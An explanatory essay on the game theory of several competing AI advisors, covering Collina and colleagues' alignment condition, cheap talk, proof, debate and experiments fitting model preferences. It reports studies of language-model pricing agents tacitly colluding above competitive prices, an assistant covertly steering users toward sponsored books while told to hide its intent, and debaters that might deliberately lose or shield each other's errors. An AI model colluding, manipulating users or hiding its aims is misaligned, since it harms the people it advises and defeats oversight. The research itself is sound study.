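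Advisors rarely have identical evidence, so Collina and colleagues use a more general idea, the common garbling. This is a signal that every relevant advisor could produce from its own evidence, adding noise if necessary. Its probabilities in each state must be the same whichever advisor produces it. For example, one advisor has a disease test that is right 90% of the time, and another has a separate test that is right 80% of the time. The first can imitate the second by reversing one result in eight at random, since 0.9 × 7/8 + 0.1 × 1/8 = 0.8. The benchmark is then what the user could achieve with an 80% test.

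The definition compares the signal only with the state, so it can treat two advisors' evidence as equivalent even when only one of them can help a user who has evidence of her own. Consider the patient who needs one drug if two test results match and another if they don't. The doctor has one result, Advisor 1 has the other, and Advisor 2 has only the outcome of a coin toss. Whichever drug the patient needs, each advisor's evidence is equally likely to take either value, so under the definition the advisors have this evidence in common. But only Advisor 1's report helps the doctor, because she can compare it with her own result. Collina and colleagues assume that a shared rule is worth the same to the user whichever advisor offers it. This is true only if the user's evidence is independent of the advisors' evidence given the state, or if the definition takes her evidence into account.

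These guarantees largely don't apply to an expert with unique knowledge. If only a drug's maker knows about a rare side effect, no rival can reveal it, and the benchmark doesn't include it. The theorem of Gradwohl and colleagues also depends on shared knowledge, because its proof begins with a rival that copies the chosen expert's rule and then improves on it. Competition may still put some pressure on such an expert if the expert wants the user's business, as it does on the sellers in *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders*.

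### A buyer who commits first

Teja and colleagues study advisors who have no knowledge in common. Two sellers each know whether their own product is good or bad. The buyer can buy from A, buy from B or buy nothing. She gains 1 from a good product, loses 1 on a bad one and gets 0 if she doesn't buy. A seller gets 1 if she buys its product, whatever the quality. No mix of the sellers' utilities therefore resembles hers, so the guarantees from the many-user paper don't help her.

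Suppose she simply buys whichever product looks better, provided that it is at least as likely to be good as bad. When the two look equally good, she chooses A with probability *p*. Teja and colleagues prove that honesty by both sellers is an equilibrium exactly when

p × P(both good) ≥ P(only A good)

(1 − p) × P(both good) ≥ P(only B good)

Adding these shows that some choice of *p* works only if it is at least as likely that both products are good as that exactly one is. When both are good, a vague seller loses the sale to an honest rival. That threat keeps sellers honest only if both products are good often enough.

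If the four combinations are equally likely, a seller can gain by lying. With p = 1/2 and an honest rival, seller A makes a sale with probability 3/8 if it is honest too. If A always calls its product good, it sells whenever B's product is bad, because the buyer then thinks A's is equally likely to be good or bad. That raises A's chance of a sale to 1/2. In another example, both products are good with probability 0.49, only A's or only B's with probability 0.15 each, and neither with probability 0.21. If both sellers are honest, each makes a sale with probability 0.395, and neither seller can do better.

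The buyer can restore honesty under any prior that gives every combination some probability if she commits to a randomised buying rule before the sellers choose what to reveal. One such rule is to buy from A with probability

p × P(both good) + P(only A good)

and from B with probability (1 − p) × P(both good) + P(only B good), using her beliefs after hearing both sellers. Her beliefs must average out to the prior, so the average of this expression is fixed, and no seller can raise its sales by changing what it reveals. When the sellers are honest, she always buys a good product if there is one, which is the most she can get. Teja and colleagues define a whole class of rules with these properties and extend it to any number of sellers. With *k* good products, for example, she can buy each with probability 1/k.

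But the theorem shows only that honesty is one equilibrium. Under the rule above, a seller's sales are the same whatever it reveals, so silence is also an equilibrium. With four equally likely combinations, the buyer would get 0 if the sellers were silent and 3/4 if they were honest.

A harsher rule in the same class solves this problem. The buyer keeps the same probabilities for products she is certain are good, and never buys any others. A seller then loses sales whenever it fails to separate its good products from its bad ones, whatever its rival does, so honesty is its only best strategy. The judge who faced the defence lawyer alone couldn't make this kind of threat, because she couldn't commit to acquitting only when certain of innocence.

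An individual shopper is in the same position, since she would be tempted to buy a product that was 90% likely to be good. A firm with a written purchasing policy might do better. Teja and colleagues acknowledge that their buyer must be able to compute complex strategies. They leave the case where sellers know something about each other's products to future work.

### Personalisation without the condition

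Tailored rules help users because each advisor can undercut its rivals one user at a time. If no advisor wants to do that, tailoring gives an advisor more power over each user. Collina and colleagues cite earlier research that found tailoring can also help or hurt when there is only one advisor. A divided audience can force the advisor to withhold information from its public messages, but sending private messages lets it exploit each listener separately.

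As an example of the second problem, a seller's assistant advises two buyers about a product that is good with probability 0.3. The assistant gains 1 from each sale, and each buyer gains 1 from buying a good product. Buyer 1 loses 1 if she buys a bad product, so she needs to be at least 1/2 sure that it is good before buying. Buyer 2 would lose 3, so she needs to be at least 3/4 sure.

| The assistant's rule | Average number of sales | Buyer 1's payoff | Buyer 2's payoff |
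|---|---|---|---|
| Full disclosure | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| The best public rule for the assistant | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| The best tailored rules for the assistant | 1 | 0 | 0 |

With a public rule, the assistant does best by meeting the cautious buyer's standard, which means recommending every good product and one in seven bad ones. Buyer 1 benefits because she gets more reliable recommendations than she would have demanded. With tailored rules, the assistant recommends three in seven bad products to her, and her payoff falls to what it would be without advice. Adding a second assistant with the same interest needn't change this, because neither would gain by giving her better advice.

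In theory, a user can't do worse than she would without advice, because she knows the rule she faces and can ignore it. Real users often seem not to know. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, had 2,012 people choose an e-book through either a search engine or an assistant running on one of five frontier models. The researchers had randomly chosen a fifth of the books to be sponsored. People chose a sponsored book 61.2% of the time with an assistant that promoted them and 22.4% of the time with ordinary search placement. Most didn't notice any steering, and "Sponsored" labels made no significant difference. When the researchers told the model to hide its intent, fewer than 10% detected it.

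That experiment measured promotion by an assistant, which doesn't require personalisation. Evidence that tailoring itself makes AI systems more persuasive is mixed. In *Tailored to you* (2026), Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues gave 992 people relationship advice from personalised or ordinary models over five days. Repeated use explained several of the changes they saw better than personalisation did, although personalisation did affect how people sought advice and shared information. They also cite a 2025 finding by Hackenburg and colleagues that tailoring political arguments had a small effect on persuasion compared with other factors, such as model size. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026), tailored appeals raised more in donations than generic ones in one of its two studies.

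These studies mostly varied how a message addressed the user. In the theory, the power comes from choosing which facts each user hears, so a small effect of tone or framing doesn't show that this power is small. Some AI agents already vary their evidence by user. An audit in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) found that agents cited sources that matched users' preferences or party affiliations.

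Tailored rules are also harder for outsiders to check. A reviewer who tests a public rule learns what every user faces. *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing* (2026) points out that a personalised model has no single behaviour to test. Such a model may also keep changing as it learns about its user. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) proposes a partial remedy in which AI agents pose as users with different personas, so that auditors can change one attribute, such as age, and compare the results. This could reveal that a system treats older users worse, but it can't show a particular user what rule she faces if the system also draws on months of her own conversations.

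## Learning, collusion and advisors who cannot commit

The guarantees so far apply to advisors in a Nash equilibrium of a game they play once. Real providers release new versions for years, watch what their rivals release and sometimes do business with them. They may never reach an equilibrium.

If each advisor can disclose everything it knows, the single-user guarantee still holds under most of these problems. The argument below uses only the assumptions of Collina and colleagues, though they don't make it themselves.

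### What an advisor can secure alone

Suppose that all the advisors have the same information and one of them discloses all of it. The user then takes her first-best action, whatever the others say. Let Vᵢ be advisor *i*'s average payoff when she does. Each advisor can secure its Vᵢ on its own by disclosing everything, because no rival can withdraw the information. In the original courtroom game, the prosecutor can secure 4/3 and the defence 2/3.

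Now consider any way of playing the game, in equilibrium or not. Let sᵢ be the amount by which advisor *i*'s average payoff falls short of Vᵢ, or zero if it doesn't. Weighting the advisors' payoffs and adding them up, as in the main proof, gives

user's utility ≥ OPT − 2ε − (w₁s₁ + … + wₖsₖ)

The user can lose more than 2ε only if an advisor with a positive weight earns less than it could have secured by disclosing.

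In repeated games, patient players can often sustain outcomes that hurt outsiders by threatening to punish anyone who breaks ranks. But an advisor can disclose in every round and collect Vᵢ on average, whatever punishment its rivals had planned. In any equilibrium of the repeated game it therefore averages at least Vᵢ, and the user averages at least OPT − 2ε. (This assumes that everyone discounts the future at the same rate.)

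The bound also covers advisors that learn by trial and error. An advisor's regret is how much more it would have earned on average if it had used the best single rule throughout and its rivals' choices had stayed the same. Full disclosure is one of the rules it could have used, so an advisor with regret of at most rᵢ earned at least Vᵢ − rᵢ on average. The user therefore loses at most 2ε plus the weighted sum of the regrets.

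Suppose the two lawyers never settle on a fixed pair of rules. In odd rounds both say nothing, and in even rounds the defence uses its half-and-half rule while the prosecutor stays silent. The prosecutor averages 7/6 and the defence 1/2, each 1/6 less than it would have got by always disclosing. The judge averages 5/3, which is 1/3 below her first-best of 2, and that gap is the sum of the lawyers' two shortfalls. An advisor's regret can be larger than its shortfall, because always disclosing may not be its best single rule. The defence would have averaged 1 by using its half-and-half rule in every round, so its regret is 1/2.

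How long an advisor takes to learn depends on whether it can work out how every candidate rule would have done. If it can, one standard method is to shift probability towards the rules that would have done best so far. With N candidate rules and payoffs between 0 and 1, this keeps expected regret per case below √(ln N / 2T) after T cases. With 100 candidates, including full disclosure, that is less than 0.05 after 1,000 cases. Learning only from one's own results is slower. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) reports that standard algorithms that learned this way in simulated two-seller markets needed between 100,000 and 10 million rounds to settle near competitive prices.

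Language models may not be low-regret learners either. Bichler and colleagues built a simple algorithm that imitates how one of their language-model sellers updated its prices, and found that the algorithm's regret never shrinks under some sequences of rival prices.

Game theorists have similar results for other games. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) describes a standard way of proving limits on how inefficient equilibria can be in settings such as traffic routing and auctions. Any limit proved this way also holds for players with low regret, with an extra loss proportional to their regret.

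In price competition, though, Bichler and colleagues point out that sellers can have low regret while prices stay well above the competitive level. A seller in such a market can guarantee itself very little on its own, which leaves a large profit for the sellers to share at the buyers' expense. In the advice game with ε = 0, by contrast, the payoffs that the advisors can each guarantee on their own already add up to the highest weighted total they could reach together.

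### Deals between advisors

For the same reason, an agreement without payments can't harm the user if every positively weighted advisor accepts it. An advisor that can get Vᵢ by refusing won't accept less. This idea of collusion is narrower than Gentzkow and Kamenica's, which also includes agreements that leave some advisors worse off.

This changes if one advisor can pay another. Suppose a unit of payoff is worth $1 to the prosecutor and $3 to the defence, and the defence offers to pay the prosecutor to say nothing.

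| | Both disclose | The prosecutor is silent, and the defence uses its half-and-half rule | Change | Value of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prosecutor | 4/3 | 2/3 | −2/3 | −$0.67 |
| Defence | 2/3 | 1 | +1/3 | +$1.00 |
| Judge | 2 | 5/3 | −1/3 | |

Any payment between $0.67 and $1 leaves both lawyers better off, and the judge gets the same payoff as she would with no advice. Commitment makes the deal easier to enforce, because the defence can pay on condition that the prosecutor commits in advance to saying nothing.

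The judge is at risk only because the two lawyers value their payoffs differently. If a unit were worth $1 to each, the deal would cost the prosecutor more than the defence gained. The defence can afford to buy silence only if a unit is worth more than twice as much to it as to the prosecutor, and the prosecutor can afford to buy the defence's silence only in the reverse case. In general, no profitable deal can leave the user worse off by more than the usual 2ε if the money value of each advisor's payoff is proportional to its weight in the hull condition.

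A merger would have the same effect as a payment, since a company that owned both advisors would care only about their total profit. The judge could try to outbid the defence. The lawyers jointly gain $0.33 and she loses 1/3 of a unit, so outbidding it is worthwhile for her if she values a unit at more than $1. Thousands of users who each lose a little would find it harder to organize a counter-offer.

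Advisors that serve several users can also trade favours. Suppose the two lawyers meet in two courts, A and B. The prosecutor cares three times as much about A as about B, and the defence cares three times as much about B as about A. They agree to say nothing in A. In B, the prosecutor will say nothing and the defence will use its half-and-half rule. Compared with full disclosure in both courts, the prosecutor gains 1/3 in A, which counts triple, and loses 2/3 in B. His net gain is 1/3, and by symmetry so is the defence's. Each judge's payoff falls to 5/3, even though the hull condition holds exactly for both judges.

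The lawyers can keep this deal without a contract if they meet often. A lawyer who breaks it gains at most 1 in that round, but loses 1/3 in every later round if both lawyers then disclose everything permanently. This deters both lawyers if they value a payoff in the next round at least 3/4 as much as the same payoff now. So the guarantee for many users in the personalised game, which holds in every equilibrium of a single round, doesn't extend to repeated play.

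### Do language models collude?

Most of the evidence comes from simulated markets in which each model sets one firm's price each round and sees its rivals' past prices but can't talk to them. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, put four firms in such a market for 200 rounds and repeated each line-up 20 times. The prompt told each model to maximize long-run profit and didn't mention rivals' strategies. Lee used each provider's cheapest model, with its reasoning turned down as far as possible. Lee's profit index is 0 at the competitive profit and 1 at the monopoly profit. The competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05.

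| Who ran the four firms | Profit index | Average price |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.79 | 1.91 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.72 | 2.29 |
| DeepSeek Flash | 0.24 | 1.51 |
| GPT-5 nano | −0.15 | 2.62 |
| Two Gemini and two Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 1.41 |

GPT-5 nano scored negative because its prices usually drifted so high that customers stopped buying, not because it competed. A Claude or Gemini firm could have raised its profit for a round by undercutting the others, but after the first 30 rounds these firms rarely changed their prices. Mixing models didn't reliably prevent collusion. The average index was 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in uniform ones, a difference that isn't statistically significant. Buyers did much better in the market with one of each model, but that result is no longer significant after Lee's correction for testing several mixtures.

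Bichler and colleagues found that how a company deploys a model can matter as much as which model it uses. In one market, all customers buy from the cheaper of two sellers. Buyers kept 15% of the available surplus when the models were given every past price, including their rival's, and set a new price each round. They kept 95% when the models were given only summaries of their own results and updated their pricing every 25 or 50 rounds. In a second market, where customers don't all choose the cheapest seller, hiding the rival's price and summarizing the history each roughly halved the price index, though individual runs varied widely.

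Instructions can also affect collusion. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-4 sellers set substantially different prices depending on whether their prompt stressed protecting profitability or mentioned that a lower price could increase sales. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), two patient GPT-5-mini agents priced 57% above the competitive level, compared with 22% for DeepSeek-R1. An instruction to avoid collusion brought patient GPT-5-mini agents to 29% below that level. But Lee cites another 2026 study, by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, in which forbidding collusion in the prompt didn't reduce it but outside enforcement did. In that study, two firms with unequal costs chose quantities instead of prices.

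*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) tested GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in markets where buyers and sellers both post offers, and found that sellers who colluded more often earned less overall. Oversight could curb collusion, although pressure to act urgently could sustain it. Lee cites a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues, who found that margins rose after both stations in a local pair adopted pricing software, but not when only one did.

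These markets differ from the advice game because all sellers gain when prices rise together, while buyers lose. The hull condition therefore fails, as it does when every drug company's model favors more prescriptions. The experiments show that some models can find a jointly profitable arrangement without discussing it. To exploit a user for whom the hull condition holds, they would also have to find a way to compensate any advisor that lost from the arrangement, and none of these experiments tested that.

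### Advice without commitment

The securing argument assumes that the user believes an advisor that promises to disclose everything. In cheap talk, an advisor chooses its message after seeing the facts, and nothing holds it to its earlier promises. Crawford and Sobel introduced the standard model of cheap talk in 1982.

Suppose a company's buyer has to decide how many servers to rent. The right number is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and her loss is the square of the distance between her choice and that number. Her only advisor knows the right number but wants her to rent 10 more, and its loss is the square of the distance between her choice and that higher number. If she took its reports at face value, it would add 10 to each one, and if she subtracted 10 to correct for this, it would add 20.

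The most informative equilibrium has only two messages. The advisor says whether the right number is below or above 30, and she rents 15 or 65. When the right number is exactly 30, the advisor would like her to rent 40, which is 25 away from both, so it has no reason to misreport. Her average squared error falls from 833 to 308. If the advisor wanted her to rent 25 or more too many, it couldn't tell her anything useful.

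Her whole remaining loss comes from the advisor's inability to commit. If it could commit, it would tell her everything. It can't make a Bayesian user rent too many servers on average, so concealing information only adds errors that it dislikes as much as she does. *Cross-verification and Persuasive Cheap Talk* (2021) notes that, for preferences of this kind, full disclosure is the best information policy for both the advisor and the user.

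Without commitment, the guarantee can fail completely even when ε is 0. In the courtroom, suppose the judge follows any rule for responding to the lawyers' messages. Whether or not the defendant is guilty, the prosecutor wants to make a conviction as likely as possible, the defence wants the opposite, and each can send the same messages. The lawyers therefore play the same zero-sum game in both cases. A zero-sum game has only one value, which here is the probability of conviction, so the judge must convict the guilty and the innocent equally often, and she gets 5/3. Longer conversations and cleverer questions don't help, because the prosecutor can say about an innocent defendant whatever he would say about a guilty one.

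### When rivals keep each other honest

Rival advisors can still help if the user has a response to conflicting reports that is bad for all of the advisors. The judge has no such response, since either verdict favors one of the lawyers. But suppose the company consults two models that are both biased toward buying 10 servers too many, and acts on the lower report. If one model reports the true number, the other can't raise the result by exaggerating, and lowering it would move it further from that model's target. Honest reporting by both models is therefore an equilibrium, however large their shared bias.

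This depends on the models reporting at the same time. In *A Model of Expertise* (2001), Krishna and Morgan studied two fully informed experts who speak in turn, with the second hearing what the first says. They found no equilibrium in which the user learns everything. Consulting the second expert never helps if both are biased in the same direction, but consulting both always helps if they are biased in opposite directions. In that case, full disclosure becomes possible when the experts can answer each other, as long as their biases aren't too extreme.

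Two advisors with equal and opposite biases are the ideal case under the hull condition. If one wants 10 servers too many and the other 10 too few, the average of their losses is the user's loss plus a constant, so ε is 0. If the advisors could commit, the user would get the first-best outcome in every equilibrium, but with cheap talk she also needs the right order of conversation and a good equilibrium.

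Honesty is easier to get when the decision has several dimensions. Suppose the company must choose a number of servers and the length of a support contract. The server maker's model is biased only towards more servers, and the support firm's model only towards a longer contract, so the company can ask each model about the other firm's product. *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (Battaglini, 2002) shows that this works much more generally. Each advisor has directions in which a small change from the user's ideal choice doesn't benefit it, and two advisors whose biases point in different directions can together reveal the truth, however large those biases are. The hull condition fails in the server example, because any mix of the two models' utilities favours buying too much of something. So cheap talk can succeed where Collina and colleagues' theorem gives no useful guarantee.

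Battaglini's result assumes that the range of possible choices is unlimited. Ambrus and Takahashi showed in 2008 that when the range is limited, full disclosure can be impossible if the advisors have large biases in sufficiently different directions.

Many of these equilibria are fragile. When the company acts on the lower of two reports, honest reporting is an equilibrium only if the two models see exactly the same number. If each makes small independent errors, a model's report matters only when it is the lower one, so the model gains by reporting a slightly higher number. *Competition in Costly Talk* (2021) describes two ways to screen out fragile equilibria. Battaglini's test is whether an equilibrium survives a small chance of error. Bagwell and Ramey's requires the user to assume that only one advisor has departed from its expected behaviour whenever that could explain what she hears.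 But small errors don't always rule out good advice. According to *Cross-verification and Persuasive Cheap Talk*, Ambrus and Lu showed in 2014 that advisors with imperfect information can come arbitrarily close to full disclosure if the range of possible states is large enough.

Letting some advisors confer can also help. *Learning from Experts* (2008) describes a model by Wolinsky in which many experts share a bias. The user sorts them into groups, and each group discusses its evidence and sends her one report. She learns more than the experts want to reveal, because each group chooses its report as if that report will determine her decision.

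Wanting to win the user's business makes advisors more candid in the selection game, but it has less effect when they cannot commit. *Threshold Tests as Quality Signals* (2021) cites a model by Li and colleagues in which each advisor gets a bonus if the user chooses it. Even with the bonus, the advisors give only a rough range for their own quality, like the advisor who says "above 30".

### Evidence that a rival can produce

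The courtroom problem disappears if the lawyers can prove things. A prosecutor with no evidence against an innocent defendant can't imitate one who has a recording of the crime. In Milgrom and Roberts's *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), advisors can withhold facts but can't invent them. A sceptical user can get a single advisor to reveal everything by assuming the worst about whatever it leaves out. If advisors compete, the user may not need to be sceptical. She reaches the right decision if, whenever she is about to make a wrong one, at least one advisor prefers the right one and can prove the facts that support it.

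The hull condition guarantees that such an advisor exists, although Collina and colleagues don't make this connection. Whatever facts the advisors have, if an action is more than 2ε worse for the user than her first-best action, the weighted sum of the advisors' utilities is also lower for that action than for the first-best one. So at least one advisor with a positive weight prefers the first-best action and can get the user to take it by proving the facts. No advisor has to commit in advance. The guarantee is also stronger than before, because the user comes within 2ε of her first-best utility for every set of facts, not just on average.

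Lipman and Seppi showed in *Robust Inference in Communication Games with Partial Provability* (1995) that a small amount of proof can be enough when informed advisors disagree. The user can provisionally accept a claim and change her mind if a rival refutes it. For example, an assistant may be unable to prove that a fare is the lowest on a route, but its rival can refute the claim by showing one cheaper ticket.

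### Paying for information

So far the advisors have known the facts at no cost. If advisor *i* has to spend κᵢ to learn them, it can secure only Vᵢ − κᵢ, so the user's guarantee under commitment falls by a further w₁κ₁ + … + wₖκₖ. If an investigation costs each lawyer 0.05, the judge is guaranteed at least 1.9. The cost of every advisor with a positive weight reduces the guarantee, even though the judge needs only one investigation.

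An advisor may also gather less evidence when it has rivals. In *Investment in Concealable Information by Biased Experts* (2017), Kartik, Lee and Suen studied experts who invest in gathering evidence and can then reveal or conceal it. An expert that stays silent looks as if it is hiding something. This suspicion hurts the expert less if a rival is likely to reveal the truth anyway, so the expert has less reason to gather evidence. They found that when experts' payoffs rise or fall in proportion to the user's belief, each expert invests less when the others invest more. The user may even do better by consulting one biased expert than by adding another with the opposite bias.

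Dewatripont and Tirole's *Advocates* (1999) is more favourable to rivalry. It considers how to pay people to look for evidence when their pay can depend only on the final decision. A single investigator who finds evidence for both sides may earn nothing for the work because the evidence cancels out, so it can be cheaper to hire an advocate for each side. Rival AI companies that advise the same user are closer to the experts Kartik and colleagues studied, who already care about the decision and whose rewards nobody designs.

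### Debate

AI debate is a proposal for supervising AI systems that know more than the people who judge them. In *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei described two systems that take turns making short statements until a human judge picks a winner. Each debater's only goal is to win, so the game is zero-sum. The hope is that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

The lawyers' failure under cheap talk shows why debate can't rely on talk alone. If the judge couldn't check any statement, two debaters could play the same game whichever answer was true, so the result wouldn't depend on the truth. In the theory of debate, the judge can check small steps. If a debater claims that a long calculation is correct, its opponent can point to the part it believes is wrong, then to a smaller part of that, until they disagree about a single step that the judge can check. Irving and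 colleagues showed that a judge who can check only short arguments could, if both debaters played perfectly, settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if it needs an enormous amount of time.

Perfect play is a strong assumption, because a dishonest debater can construct an argument so complicated that nobody can find the mistake in reasonable time. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras addressed this problem in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One system, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims, and another, the estimator, says how likely each is to be true. To argue that some code works, for example, the prover has to supply enough tests that the conclusion doesn't depend on any one of them. They prove that an honest prover can always win if it finds a stable breakdown of this kind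 into solvable parts. An honest estimator wins on average against a dishonest prover, using about as much computation as its opponent. When no stable breakdown exists, the method rejects the prover's argument even if the claim is true.

Collina and colleagues see the systems' goals as the main difference between their setting and debate. Their advisors' payoffs depend on what the user does, not on being declared the winner, and the advisors may share some goals with one another. Debate needs no hull condition because the trainer decides what the debaters are rewarded for, but the training has to succeed. A debater whose goals also included a particular decision by the judge might deliberately lose, and two debaters that shared such a goal might avoid exposing each other's errors.

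### Which model fits deployed advisors?

Collina and colleagues argue that a model can commit because its weights are fixed, but Bichler and colleagues' results suggest that fixed weights are a weak basis for commitment. Prices in their markets depended on the information the models received and how often they acted, and an operator can change both without retraining the models.

Even a provider that updates its model often is committed to a fixed rule within a conversation, because it rarely rewrites the model after seeing a particular user's question. But the user may not know what the rule is. If a provider releases a more slanted version without saying so, it can profit until users notice. Large changes are easy to detect. About 50 trials of each version would usually be enough to notice a fall in sponsored recommendations from 71% to 45%, the change in GPT-4o that Maier and colleagues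 inferred. Noticing a rise from 45% to 50% would take about 1,600 trials of each. An outside tester could run that many on a product that treats everyone alike, but not on an assistant that draws on a long memory of one user.

Cheap talk is therefore the more realistic model for advice that nobody can check, from systems that change often or remember their users, and in that case the hull condition alone guarantees the user little. Commitment is a reasonable approximation for a stable public version that independent testers examine regularly. Users can verify many other claims even if the model changes. A travel assistant can link to a cheaper fare, which the traveller can confirm before she pays, but she has to trust its claim that she would enjoy Mumbai more in November.

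## Do the preferences of real models satisfy the condition?

The guarantees in the main theorem and its variants are useful only if the alignment error ε is small for the advisors a user can consult. Collina and colleagues give two reasons to expect this: a statistical argument about imperfect training, and experiments in which they fitted language models' ratings to a user's. Other researchers have measured how often models from different companies make the same mistakes and whether models favour the companies that made them.

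### Averaging out independent errors

In the statistical argument, developers aim for the user's utility function and miss it randomly and independently. How many advisors are needed for the plain average of their utilities to be within ε of the user's everywhere?

For a single action in a single state, Hoeffding's inequality gives the answer. This is a standard result about averages of independent numbers between 0 and 1, and it limits the chance that the average of *k* utilities is off by more than ε to 2e^(−2kε²). There are |A| × |Y| combinations of action and state, so the chance that the average is off by more than ε for any of them is at most |A||Y| times as large. Requiring this to be less than a chosen failure probability δ, and solving for *k*, gives

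k > ln(2|A||Y|/δ) / (2ε²)

With 10 actions, 100 states, an ε of 0.05 and 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), the user needs about 2,120 advisors. Ten times as many states would raise this only to about 2,580, because the number of advisors needed grows with the logarithm of the number of states. Halving ε would quadruple the number of advisors needed.

No user has 2,120 advisors, and with five, the formula gives an ε above 1, which guarantees nothing. But the formula allows for errors as large as the scale permits, and real errors may be smaller. If they follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1, about 66 advisors are enough in the same example, which is still far more than the number of companies that train leading models.

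A shared error, like the drug companies' bias towards prescribing, is a bigger problem because extra advisors don't reduce it. If every medical model overvalues surgery by 0.2 compared with other treatments, the average stays at least 0.1 away from the doctor's utility, however many models she consults.

Unequal weights can help when the advisors have the same bias to different degrees. Suppose one model overvalues surgery by 0.3, a second overvalues it by 0.1 and a third undervalues it by 0.1. Putting half the weight on each of the last two cancels the bias. If the third model instead overvalued surgery by 0.05, the best weighted average would use that model alone and still overvalue surgery by 0.05, because weights can't be negative. So whenever some advisors' interests depart from the user's in one direction, she needs at least one advisor whose interests depart in the opposite direction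 or don't depart at all.

### A hundred prompts to one model

Collina and colleagues' first experiments used 100 artificial advisors. In one, the advisors and a simulated user rated 1,000 short moral scenarios from the ETHICS dataset on a scale from "definitely wrong" to "definitely right". The user was gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, prompted to answer as an everyday person who relies on gut feeling. Each advisor was the same model with a different rewording of that prompt, such as an instruction to judge like someone who thinks with their heart.

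In the other experiment, the advisors rated films from MovieLens, a collection of ratings by real viewers. Each advisor's prompt was a rewording of the same instruction, to rate films as an average viewer would. The "user's" rating of each film was its average human rating, for films with at least 20 ratings.

For each dataset, Collina and colleagues looked for the non-negative weights that brought the mix of the advisors' ratings closest to the user's. They chose the weights on four fifths of the data and measured the error on the remaining fifth, rotating until every fifth had served as the test. They also varied the number of advisors from 1 to 100. These are the results with all 100:

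| | ETHICS | MovieLens |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in squared error compared with the best single advisor | 52% | 75% |
| The same, if the weights must add up to 1 | 52% | 71% |
| Average number of advisors with a positive weight (weights free) | 18 | 26 |

Squared error makes the improvement look larger than it is. A 52% fall in squared error corresponds to a fall of about 31% in the typical error (its square root), and a 75% fall corresponds to a fall of 50%. Still, the best mix was clearly closer to the user than any single advisor. The error kept falling as Collina and colleagues added advisors, though each one helped less than the last.

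The plain average did badly, and for films it was worse than the best single advisor. This is consistent with the theorem, which allows unequal weights, but it counts against the noise argument. If the advisors' errors had been independent and zero on average, averaging 100 of them would have cut the squared error to about a hundredth of a typical advisor's. Rewording a prompt evidently doesn't produce independent errors, which is unsurprising when one model gives all the answers.

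The ETHICS result may also look better than it should because the user was simulated by prompting the same model as the advisors. Any blind spot in gpt-4.1-mini would affect both the user and the advisors, so it wouldn't be measured as an error. The film ratings avoid this problem, but an average over many viewers is less idiosyncratic than one viewer's taste and may be easier to match.

Collina and colleagues then tried advisors that differed more. For the moral scenarios, they wrote six characters: a utilitarian, a deontologist (who judges actions by rules and duties), a virtue ethicist, a legal analyst, a social justice advocate and an everyday intuitionist. For films, they used fans of six genres. They reworded the prompts for these characters to get 100 advisors again, and the results were similar. This is a better test, since a legal analyst told to ignore morality is plausibly a badly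 misaligned advisor. But the everyday intuitionist closely resembles the "user" in the ETHICS test, so some advisors in that group were nearly aligned from the start.

### Survey answers

A third test uses OpinionQA, which covers rival models and individual people. Santurkar and colleagues built this dataset in 2023 from Pew Research Center surveys of Americans, and it records how nine language models of that time answered the same multiple-choice questions. For each question, Collina and colleagues gave a respondent a utility of 1 for the answer she chose and 0 for the others. A model's utility for an answer was the probability the model gave it. They fitted the utilities of 50 random respondents from each of several surveys.

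The best weighted mix again came closer to the respondents than the best single model did, and the error generally fell as the number of models grew. However, a mix can reduce squared error just by hedging. Suppose one model always gives the first of two possible answers and another always gives the second, so neither helps to predict which one a respondent will choose. If she chooses each answer half the time, either model alone has an average squared error of 1/2. An equal mix of the two has an error of 1/4, even though it doesn't favour her answer over the other one. A constant prediction of 1/2 would do just as well, and the fits would be easier to interpret if Collina and colleagues had compared them with a constant.

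In their paper on many users, Collina and colleagues treated demographic groups, rather than individuals, as the users. They divided survey respondents in nine ways, such as by religion, income or political ideology, and defined a group's utility for an answer as the share of its members who chose it. The questions came from a 2017 survey on topics including gender and a 2021 survey on topics including the economy and democracy. Collina and colleagues tested both weak and strong market alignment.

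In the test of weak market alignment, the best weighted mix of the models' utilities came closer to the groups' utilities than the best single model or the plain average did. The match improved as the number of models grew. Weighting mattered most for religion and political party, where the groups disagree more. For race and sex in the 2021 survey, the plain average of all the models did almost as well as the best mix.

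Among the ideological groups, the "very conservative" one was always the hardest to match. Among income groups in the 2021 survey, it was people earning at least $100,000. The error for the hardest group was typically 5 to 20% above the average for that way of dividing people, so the average understates the error for some users.

The test covers only half of weak market alignment, which also requires an advisor's utility to be a sum of separate parts, one for each user. Collina and colleagues defined each model's utility as the average of its scores across groups, so the models met this requirement automatically. A real company's utility might not divide by user, like that of the political campaign that cares only about winning.

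The fitting error for strong market alignment was 30 to 40% larger than for the weak version, although the two errors come from different regressions and aren't strictly comparable. The weights made a bigger difference, because the guarantee for public rules multiplies the error by 1/λ, where λ is the largest weight that any relevant advisor gives the user. Even if an advisor matched five groups perfectly and weighted them equally, the multiplier would be 5.

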